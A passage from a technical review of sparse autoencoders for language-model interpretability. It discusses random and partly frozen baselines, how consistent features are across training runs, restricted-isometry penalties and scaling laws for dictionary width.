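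The test is also probably harder than recovering features from a language model. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, recovering codes for $k$ active features out of $m$ took about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions. By this formula, the test needs 203 dimensions, twice the number available. Recovering 160 active features out of 73,728 needs about 1,960, fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B.

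Difficulty cannot explain every failure, because TopK found nearly every feature when all features were equally frequent. BatchTopK could represent the same dictionary and differs from TopK only in sharing its budget of active latents across a batch, so its failure probably arose in training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler rule trains more stably, but they did not test this.

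They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka better than JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The two studies measured similarity differently, but the reversal suggests that training settings matter a great deal. The four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance as on feature recovery, so reconstruction was a good guide to feature recovery in this test.

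### Three partly random autoencoders

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

1. The *frozen decoder* has random atoms that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets.
2. The *frozen encoder* has random rows that never change. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
3. The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random atoms and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder trains freely.

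They drew the random directions either uniformly or with the same covariance as real activations, which favours directions in which activations vary most. Reconstruction was generally better with the covariance-matched draw for the frozen decoder and with the uniform draw for the frozen encoder. The table uses those choices, with a uniform draw for the soft-frozen decoder. It shows BatchTopK results at an L0 of 160, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They trained all the autoencoders on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

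| Model and autoencoder | Explained variance | Explanation score | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Gemma, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Gemma, frozen decoder | 0.570 | no average given | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Gemma, frozen encoder | 0.475 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
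| Llama, fully trained | 0.805 | – | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| Llama, soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | – | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Llama, frozen decoder | 0.426 | – | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| Llama, frozen encoder | 0.424 | – | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

Results were similar for JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma. Explained variance was 0.85 with full training, 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder, about 0.60 with a frozen encoder and 0.58 with a frozen decoder.

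### Whether the baselines match

The headline comparison between the baselines and fully trained autoencoders is 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The three baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.87 on explanations and 0.73 on editing, but only 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing, but only 0.55 on editing, where an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5.

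Some individual comparisons are close. With JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma, a frozen decoder with uniformly random atoms scored 0.702 on one-latent probing, against 0.704 for full training. With five latents, the scores were 0.771 and 0.843. Across two architectures, three layers and five kinds of baseline, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

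A statistically insignificant difference is only weak evidence that two scores match, because the scores are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For one-latent probing, two single scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap of 0.03 is slightly below that threshold.

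A sparse autoencoder that has learned nothing can also score close to a trained one on the editing test. On Llama, one frozen-decoder baseline collapsed during training. It explained no variance, and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5, which is chance. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for its fully trained counterpart. Similar editing scores on Llama are therefore weak evidence that the baselines learned useful features.

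The February abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract on the ICML 2026 website still uses the word "match", but concludes only that current measures cannot confirm that autoencoders do so. The results support this narrower conclusion much better.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

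A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If an atom starts in the random direction $r$, it can move to

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random atom typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a given feature. By turning towards that feature, it can raise this to about 0.6 without breaking the constraint.

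Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random atom starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a particular feature is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder must succeed by combining nearly random directions through tiny adjustments. The calculation rules out a close match, but an atom with a similarity of 0.6 can still carry a lot of information about a feature.

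Letting the atoms move also improved reconstruction. With BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma and uniformly random starting atoms, explained variance was 0.430 when the atoms could not move, 0.785 when they could move by up to 37 degrees, and 0.852 when they could move freely. The limited movement therefore produced 84 per cent of the gain from training the atoms freely.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit after watching an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder train. After a tenth of the training steps, it explained 0.82 of the variance, against 0.86 at the end, and its atoms' similarities to their starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. They take this as a sign of *lazy training*, in which a network reduces its loss without moving far from its random start. But it also means the soft-frozen decoder can move about as far as an ordinary decoder does while making most of its progress, so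 the soft-frozen autoencoder is better described as partly trained than as random.

The high explanation score of the autoencoder with a frozen decoder is even less surprising, because the score depends on when latents are active, and the encoder, which determines this, was trained. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test. Most latents in that autoencoder scored poorly, but one of the best responded to the names of sports teams. A few of the 73,728 random encoder rows can evidently pick out recognisable concepts once training has set their thresholds.

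### Shuffling the atoms

Chanin's audit included two simpler controls on a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents. One kept the trained encoder but shuffled the atoms, so each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other used random weights throughout, with a threshold chosen to give the same L0. Neither control received further training.

| Measure | Trained | Atoms shuffled | All weights random |
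|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Removing a false cue (SCR) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted removal (TPP) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or explanation scores, which confirms that neither can detect a bad decoder. A frozen decoder can lower these scores only by changing what the encoder learns.

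Korznikov and colleagues also suggest that in a large enough set of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, and the random autoencoder's 0.744 on probing supports this. Its explanation score of 0.694 is less impressive, since always answering "inactive" scores 0.71 in SAEBench's standard test. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so the soft-frozen decoder's 0.87 is well above the 0.5 that a useless description would score.

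SCR and TPP do respond to the decoder, but Chanin recommends against using either. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial autoencoder with perfect atoms and codes scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. On Gemma, when the test switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training progressed. These results weaken the evidence from earlier comparisons that rely on removing a false cue, including some that favour Matryoshka autoencoders.

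### What the baselines reveal about each part

Whether freezing the encoder or the decoder does more damage depends on how the random directions are drawn. With uniform directions, autoencoders with a frozen encoder explained more variance than those with a frozen decoder in all six combinations of architecture and layer, which suggests that learning the decoder matters more than learning the encoder. With covariance-matched directions, those with a frozen decoder did better in five of the six combinations, and the exception was the run that collapsed. Neither result shows which part limits an ordinary autoencoder, where both are trained.

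The other scores mostly depend on which part of the autoencoder each test uses. On layer 12 of Gemma, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder did better at probing, which depends on the encoder, and the one with a frozen encoder did better at editing, which also needs good decoder atoms. This pattern did not appear on Llama.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large random dictionary is rich enough for a trained encoder to select useful atoms from it, although they do not claim to have confirmed this. In earlier work on image recognition, *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) found that randomly chosen training examples worked as well as a learned dictionary, and that a good encoder mattered more. But random examples carry information about the data that random directions lack. Using covariance-matched atoms, which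 carry some of this information, raised the frozen decoder's explained variance on Gemma from 0.430 to 0.570.

Selection can be at most part of the explanation, because the fully frozen decoder falls far behind the soft-frozen one in both reconstruction and editing on layer 12 of Gemma. If choosing well from random atoms were enough, the two should do about equally well.

### Autoencoders trained on random language models

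A different control randomises the language model and trains the whole autoencoder as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They tested the models with their original untrained weights. They also replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, both with and without replacing the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). Finally, they gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent vector.

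They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents and sampled 100 latents from each. A language model described each latent, then judged whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated it. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. That fits an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, in which explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

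A random network can produce explainable latents because it preserves structure already present in its input. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)\,z.$$

The dictionary changes while the code $z$ stays the same. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, word embeddings became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random two-layer network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or also create it.

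Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and randomised models differed in how widely their activity was spread over distinct tokens, which they measured using entropy. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread equally over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract properties. In randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

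Replies to the paper focused on these single-token latents. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that such latents inflate the scores of random models, because "active on this token" is the easiest description to write and to check. The commenter still considered the paper a valid contribution, and also quoted Bricken and colleagues' account of their random model, which had latents for tokens such as "file" and "nature" but also other latents that they could not interpret.

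This criticism is compatible with Heap and colleagues' conclusion that a high average explanation score does not establish that autoencoders learn anything extra from trained models. They do not rule out that autoencoders do so, and they recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised models and measuring how abstract the latents are. Korznikov and colleagues similarly propose training their three baselines alongside every new design and comparing each measure separately, over several seeds where possible. In their experiments, each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU.

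## Whether repeated training finds the same features

Another way to test an autoencoder is to train it twice on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights, and compare the results. If the activations are sparse sums of one set of directions and training recovers those directions, both runs should learn the same features in a different order. In practice, the features often differ. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

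### Agreement and correctness

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that gives a reason to expect separate training runs to find the same features. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the same activations exactly with $k$ active latents. If no activation has two such codes in the same dictionary, and the data contain enough combinations of features, the two dictionaries must be identical up to order and scale. These conditions are hard to meet. For 16 latents with three active, the theorem requires 940,800 well-chosen activations, and no real autoencoder reconstructs exactly.

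Even without the theorem, a low similarity between matched atoms shows that the two runs cannot both have recovered the same feature. Two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.3, for example, are 73 degrees apart, so at least one is 36 degrees or more from the true direction, wherever that lies. Both atoms could still be correct if they represent different features, since a dictionary with too few atoms can hold only some of them. If each run perfectly learned a random half of the true features, every atom would be correct but only half would have a match in the other run.

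Agreement between runs proves less, because runs can share a mistake. In the absorption example, the objective favours an atom that combines "short" with "starts with S". Every run could learn that atom and agree perfectly, even though its cosine similarity with the "short" feature is only 0.71. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, by Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, calls consistency across runs "statistical identifiability" and a match with the underlying truth "structural identifiability".

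Runs can also agree because of how an experiment is set up, as when the Archetypal runs started from the same cluster centres. Brzozowski and Chung recommend starting runs from different atoms and checking whether the runs' atoms move closer together during training. They also warn that cosine similarity misleads when activations have a large mean. On Pythia-160M, subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centres from 0.36 to 0.002. Atoms that stay near the mean can therefore look alike even if they represent different things.

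### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. To compare two runs, they matched latents one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the total similarity of the pairs. They did this once using encoder rows and once using atoms. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave the same pair and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

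By this standard, two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, had reported 53 per cent in an earlier post for what appears to be the same experiment. Even with nine runs, about 35 per cent of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents had recognisable meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 in a test where guessing scores 0.5. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore probably misses some interpretable features.

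The fraction of features shared between training runs fell as dictionaries got wider. The 30 per cent figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a dictionary with 131,000 latents, but the language model is also different in that comparison. Agreement fell when more latents could be active and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption tends to get worse with fewer active latents and longer training, the same conditions that increased agreement.

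On GPT-2, ReLU and gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty learned more of the same features across runs than TopK autoencoders did. In the published version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that TopK runs may have more trouble reaching the same optimum because the training objective has many local optima and TopK's output jumps whenever one latent displaces another.

Song and colleagues found the opposite order on Pythia-160M, where TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven designs. Their TopK dictionaries, with 16,384 latents, had an average similarity of 0.80 after matching. This average is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent figure, which is the share of latents that pass a strict test. The reversed order is harder to explain. It may partly reflect tuning, since Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest agreement. Their L1 autoencoder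 also had many rarely active latents, which match poorly in any design. For TopK, latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, against 0.96 for the most frequently active ones.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) agree with Paulo and Belrose on this point. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contain an atom with a cosine similarity to it of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5 per cent do.

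| Autoencoder | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU autoencoders, the most repeatable design here, reconstruct worst and also did poorly on most of SAEBench. Choosing a design by agreement between training runs alone would therefore be a mistake. More training does not remove the instability, since the share of unstable features in TopK autoencoders levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

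All three groups kept the order of the training data fixed, so their figures measure the effect of the starting weights and give little evidence about the effect of changing the data order.

### Latents that fail to reappear

Removing the unstable latents does little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones are rarely active, and reconstruction and next-token prediction still worsened much less than when they switched off the stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automated descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

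The individual atoms of these latents rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same low-dimensional region of activation space in every run, so the latents are not simply noise. To show how this can happen, the researchers built a small artificial example with 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. TopK runs found the 80 almost every time, but an atom from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. Any two non-parallel atoms in the plane span it, so the data do not determine which ones to use. It is unknown whether this explains most unstable latents in real models.

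Agreement between training runs also distinguished trained from untrained language models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although explanation scores could still be high.

### One dictionary, two codes

People reading an autoencoder's output look mainly at which latents are active. Nelson and colleagues therefore argue that repeated training should produce consistent codes as well as consistent dictionaries, and show that consistent dictionaries do not guarantee consistent codes.

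The three-atom example from the start has this problem. The activation $(2.2,\,1.6)$ equals both $d_1+2d_2$ and $2.2\,d_1+1.6\,d_3$, so two runs with identical atoms could encode it as $(1,2,0)$ and $(2.2,0,1.6)$, each with two active latents and no error. An L1 penalty would be lower for the first code, because its values add up to 3 instead of 3.8, but TopK has no such penalty.

Their theorem covers any budget of $k\ge2$ active latents, provided the activation has at least $k$ dimensions and the dictionary at least $k+2$ atoms. It says that a dictionary exists for which every continuous encoder has a rival. The rival is also continuous, uses at most $k$ latents and has an identical reconstruction, but activates different latents on some inputs. For $k=2$, the proof can use the atoms

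$$(1,0),\quad(0,1),\quad\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1),\quad\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

The first two atoms span the plane, and so do the last two, so any reconstruction can be rewritten with either pair. The activation $(3,3)$ has the codes $(3,3,0,0)$ and $(0,0,\sqrt5,\sqrt5)$, which have no active latent in common. At least one of the two rewritings has a different support from the original encoder's code. For larger $k$, the proof swaps these two pairs and keeps the other $k-2$ active atoms.

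This settles the general question, but it is weak evidence about trained autoencoders. In the proof's dictionary, all the atoms lie in $k$ dimensions, which would be 40 of the 768 in Nelson and colleagues' experiments. The rival encoder also need not work in one pass or be one that training would find. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the related point that even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary does not guarantee the correct codes.

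### Restricted isometry and its penalty

The restricted isometry property rules such ambiguity out. A dictionary has it at order $s$ if some $\delta<1$ satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2\le\|Dz\|_2^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|_2^2$$

for every code $z$ with at most $s$ active latents. As *Stop Probing, Start Coding* explains, codes with $k$ active latents need order $2k$. If two such codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, then $D(z-z')=0$. Their difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, so the left-hand inequality forces it to be zero, and the codes are the same.

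In the three-atom example, every pair of atoms satisfies the condition with $\delta=0.8$. All three together fail it because the dictionary maps the difference between the two codes above, $(-1.2,\,2,\,-1.6)$, to zero.

Checking this requirement for a real dictionary is infeasible, because with 4,096 atoms and $k=40$ there are about $10^{170}$ sets of 80 atoms. Nelson and colleagues relax it to an approximate form that has to hold only for the combined set of atoms in the codes of two actual activations. The guarantee then covers only data similar to what was tested.

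To turn this into a penalty, take a set $S$ of atoms of length one, and let $G$ be the matrix of their inner products. The property holds on that set when every eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of $G$ lies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. The penalty is the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1, which equals the sum of squared overlaps per atom:

$$R(S)=\frac1{|S|}\sum_i(\lambda_i-1)^2=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{i\ne j}(d_i^\top d_j)^2.$$

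For $d_1$ and $d_2$, whose inner product is 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the penalty is 0.36. The penalty is an average, so it can be low even when one eigenvalue is far from 1, whereas $\delta$ depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1.

During training, $S$ contains the $2k$ latents with the largest absolute scores for one activation: the $k$ selected latents and the next $k$, which are the most likely to be confused with them. The penalty can be estimated with one random vector per set, without computing eigenvalues. OrtSAE pushes atoms away from their closest neighbours in random groups, whereas this penalty acts on atoms that are candidates for representing the same activation.

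A second theorem gives conditions under which the dictionaries and codes from two runs nearly agree. Both runs must satisfy the approximate property, use sufficiently varied combinations of latents and values, and reconstruct every activation with a small error. The remaining disagreement then shrinks in proportion to the error. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on the variety of values was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger condition, under which the conclusion still holds.

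For activations of length one and $k=40$, the theorem requires every error to be shorter than about 0.007, even if the atoms are perpendicular. The best autoencoder on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to a length of about 0.38. The theorem gives a reason to expect better reconstruction to help, but it does not apply to any of the autoencoders trained on real activations.

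### Four designs compared

Nelson and colleagues started with a TopK autoencoder and added signed latents (AbsTopK), then the penalty, then an encoder with five learned steps. They trained each design several times and matched the atoms of each pair of runs. Code overlap is again the share of active latents that two runs have in common. They also recomputed the codes with the same solver, orthogonal matching pursuit, for every design. The synthetic data below have 4,096 random true atoms.

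| Data and autoencoder | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap, own encoder | Code overlap, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic, AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, with penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, penalty and five steps | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
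| Pythia, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia, with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia, penalty and five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On the synthetic data, the AbsTopK dictionaries nearly matched, but two runs agreed on only about 26 of 40 active latents (an overlap of 0.487). The solver reached an overlap of 0.914 with the same atoms, so most of the disagreement came from the one-pass encoder. Five steps removed almost all of that disagreement. This is strong evidence that a weak encoder can make codes unstable even when the dictionary is good.

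The penalty made no difference there, probably because random atoms in 768 dimensions already overlap very little. When the true atoms formed clusters, the penalty raised code overlap from 0.393 to 0.497, and adding the five steps raised it to 0.873. But the five steps also raised $R$ from 0.095 to 0.230. Because the clustered true atoms overlap, the atoms of an accurate dictionary should overlap too, and the penalty may have kept the one-pass autoencoder from learning one.

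On Pythia, the five steps lowered the error but cut the number of active latents that two runs shared from about 28 to 22. The penalty had already reduced this overlap, although it made the solver's codes more consistent. According to the paper's abstract, its two final designs have lower error and better stability than TopK. On Pythia, neither design has both if stability is measured by code overlap, since the penalised one-pass design reconstructs worse than TopK and the five-step design overlaps less. Code values do differ less between runs of the five-step design than between runs of TopK (0.297 of their average length against 0.492), so the latents on which the five-step runs disagree must be mostly weak. The extra steps also reduced code overlap on the vision model DINOv2, from 0.585 to 0.356.

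### Why extra steps reduced agreement on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues think optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. The five-step encoder reconstructs best, so it is evidently expressive enough, and they infer that training settles on different solutions in different runs. They also acknowledge that 4,096 latents may be too few.

The dictionaries themselves became less consistent. With the same solver, overlap fell from 0.472 to 0.343 when the atoms came from the five-step design, so the new encoder's codes cannot be the only cause of the inconsistency.

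Better optimisation would help runs agree only if one dictionary is clearly best. With about 15 per cent of the squared length unexplained, many different dictionaries may do almost equally well, as with the atoms in Gerasimov and colleagues' plane. Having too few latents could have a similar effect. When Song and colleagues trained 80 latents on data with 800 true features, the learned atoms had an average similarity of 0.75 with the true features but only 0.60 with the atoms from another run. Having too many latents can also reduce agreement. With 160 latents for 80 features, the average similarity was 0.95 with the true features and 0.77 between runs, because several atoms could represent the same feature.

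A stronger encoder may also make more dictionaries workable. A one-pass encoder needs atoms that it can detect with fixed rows, while an encoder with five steps is less restricted. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) supports this indirectly. It restricts the encoder by fixing the inner product of each encoder row with its own atom at one, and this increased agreement between runs for both ReLU and TopK.

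Comparing the errors of individual five-step runs would help to distinguish these explanations. If poor optimisation is the cause, some runs should reach a clearly lower error than others, and the best runs should find similar features. If many solutions fit equally well, runs with equally low errors will still find different features.

### Agreement and performance on other tests

Agreement between training runs did not predict how well Nelson and colleagues' four designs performed on SAEBench. AbsTopK had the most repeatable codes on Pythia but the lowest scores for probing and targeted removal. The five-step design was the least repeatable but disturbed the language model least.

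The differences between the designs are too small or unreliable to rank them, except in their effect on the language model. The probing scores span only 0.003, and in an audit, Chanin advises against using either removal test.

Combining repeated runs can also produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and trained the result briefly. The new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, remained competitive on SAEBench, and had far fewer unstable latents. This method requires training several autoencoders to obtain one.

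## How the trade-offs change with dictionary and model size

A dictionary's width affects how well training runs agree and may also affect which design does best. "Size" can mean the width of the dictionary, the compute used to train it, or the size of the language model. These have different effects, and comparisons often change more than one at once.

### The scaling laws of 2024

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 and on smaller models with the same architecture, five-sixths of the way through each network. They first asked how low the error can go for a given amount of compute. With the error normalised by the variance, their fit is

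$$L(C)=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the training compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's own pretraining took. Raising $C$ a hundredfold, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, lowers the predicted error from 0.31 to 0.24.

They then trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving, and varied the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}.$$

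For a fixed $k$, the left-hand term is a power of the width, with an exponent of $0.017+0.042\ln k$. The right-hand term doesn't depend on width, so it acts as a floor. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Active latents | Width exponent | Error with 16,384 latents | Error with 131,072 latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

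Extra width helps more when more latents can be active. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many latents at $k=32$ but only 23 times as many at $k=128$. The formula holds only while $k$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

The floors are unreliable. The compute law has a floor of 0.09, but the joint law reaches that value only with more than 300,000 active latents. No floor can hold at unlimited width, where a dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, which an autoencoder can learn only extremely slowly. Over practical widths, a very slow decline is hard to distinguish from a floor.

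They also warn against comparing errors across dictionary widths, because a wider dictionary can convey more information with the same number of active latents. Specifying which 32 of 32,768 latents are active takes about 360 bits, while specifying 32 of 16.8 million takes about 650. Some of the improvement from width therefore comes from using more bits to describe each activation.

### What width costs in training data

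The number of tokens needed for convergence grew with dictionary width $n$ roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 Small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. Since a one-pass encoder's compute per token rises in proportion to width, total compute goes up about 45-fold.

Even so, with $k$ fixed, the average latent in the wider dictionary is active on fewer than half as many training tokens in total, so it has less to learn from. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break, because the training signal per latent would otherwise approach zero. Having too few examples of each concept was also a likely reason why dictionary learning failed with 10,000 synthetic concepts.

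The largest autoencoder in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" has 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. There was not enough compute to train it to convergence, so it does not test the joint scaling law at that width. Its error would probably have fallen further with more training.

### Anthropic's method for choosing width and steps

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic planned its autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so on a fixed budget, an autoencoder with more latents gets fewer training steps. For example, a budget that covers 1 million latents for 400,000 steps also covers 4 million for 100,000.

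To find the best balance between width and number of training steps, the team trained autoencoders over a grid of both, keeping the L1 penalty and most other settings fixed. For each compute budget, they picked the combination with the lowest training loss. The best width and number of steps both followed power laws in compute, with width growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to set the number of steps for its largest run, and extrapolated a similar trend in the learning rate.

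The three finished autoencoders read the residual stream halfway through the model. Each had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance.

| Width | Dead latents | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

A 32-fold increase in width gave about 11 times as many working latents. OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder was only half as wide as Anthropic's largest but had more working latents, over 15 million. Both groups counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. The two autoencoders were trained on different language models, but the comparison suggests that nominal width is a poor guide to the number of working latents unless the share of dead latents is also reported.

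Choosing a dictionary's width by minimising training loss also depends on how well that loss tracks feature quality. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low training loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they say they have little confidence that this loss is the best objective. The same kind of loss favours absorption, so the width that minimises it may not give the cleanest features.

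### Larger language models at a fixed L0

With 32 active latents, autoencoders for larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more total latents to reach the same error. Their error also fell more slowly as latents were added. A dictionary size that works for a small model will therefore reconstruct a large model's activations less accurately.

The reason is less clear. A larger model may represent more features at once, which would make a fixed L0 of 32 increasingly restrictive. The experiment would then partly measure the damage from setting L0 too low. Gao and colleagues also found that most GPT-2 Small latents seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen activations, while a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a clear single meaning.

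A language model's parameter count is also a poor guide to the size of the autoencoding problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Its activations have 2,048 entries, the same number as those of Qwen3-1.7B. An autoencoder of a given width therefore has the same number of weights for either model, even though the larger model may represent far more features in activations of the same size.

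### The part of the error that width does not remove

Joshua Engels and colleagues divided an autoencoder's error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. For example, if a penalty makes every reconstruction a tenth too short, the error is a tenth of the activation, and a linear function predicts it perfectly. Features that have no atom can also leave a predictable error if their directions are distinct enough for a linear function to recover them from the activation.

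Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, cite a finding that the remainder of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 while width grew about tenfold, so the extra atoms there must have reduced mainly the predictable part. They also cite tests in which replacing a layer's activation with its reconstruction raised the language model's loss several times as much as a random error of the same size.

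These results don't settle whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the remaining error. The scaling laws were all fitted using one-pass encoders, so their error floors may include some amortisation gap, which is the extra error from not optimising the codes for each sample. Fitting the same laws with a per-sample solver on the same activations would show how large that gap is.

### Features that form curved surfaces

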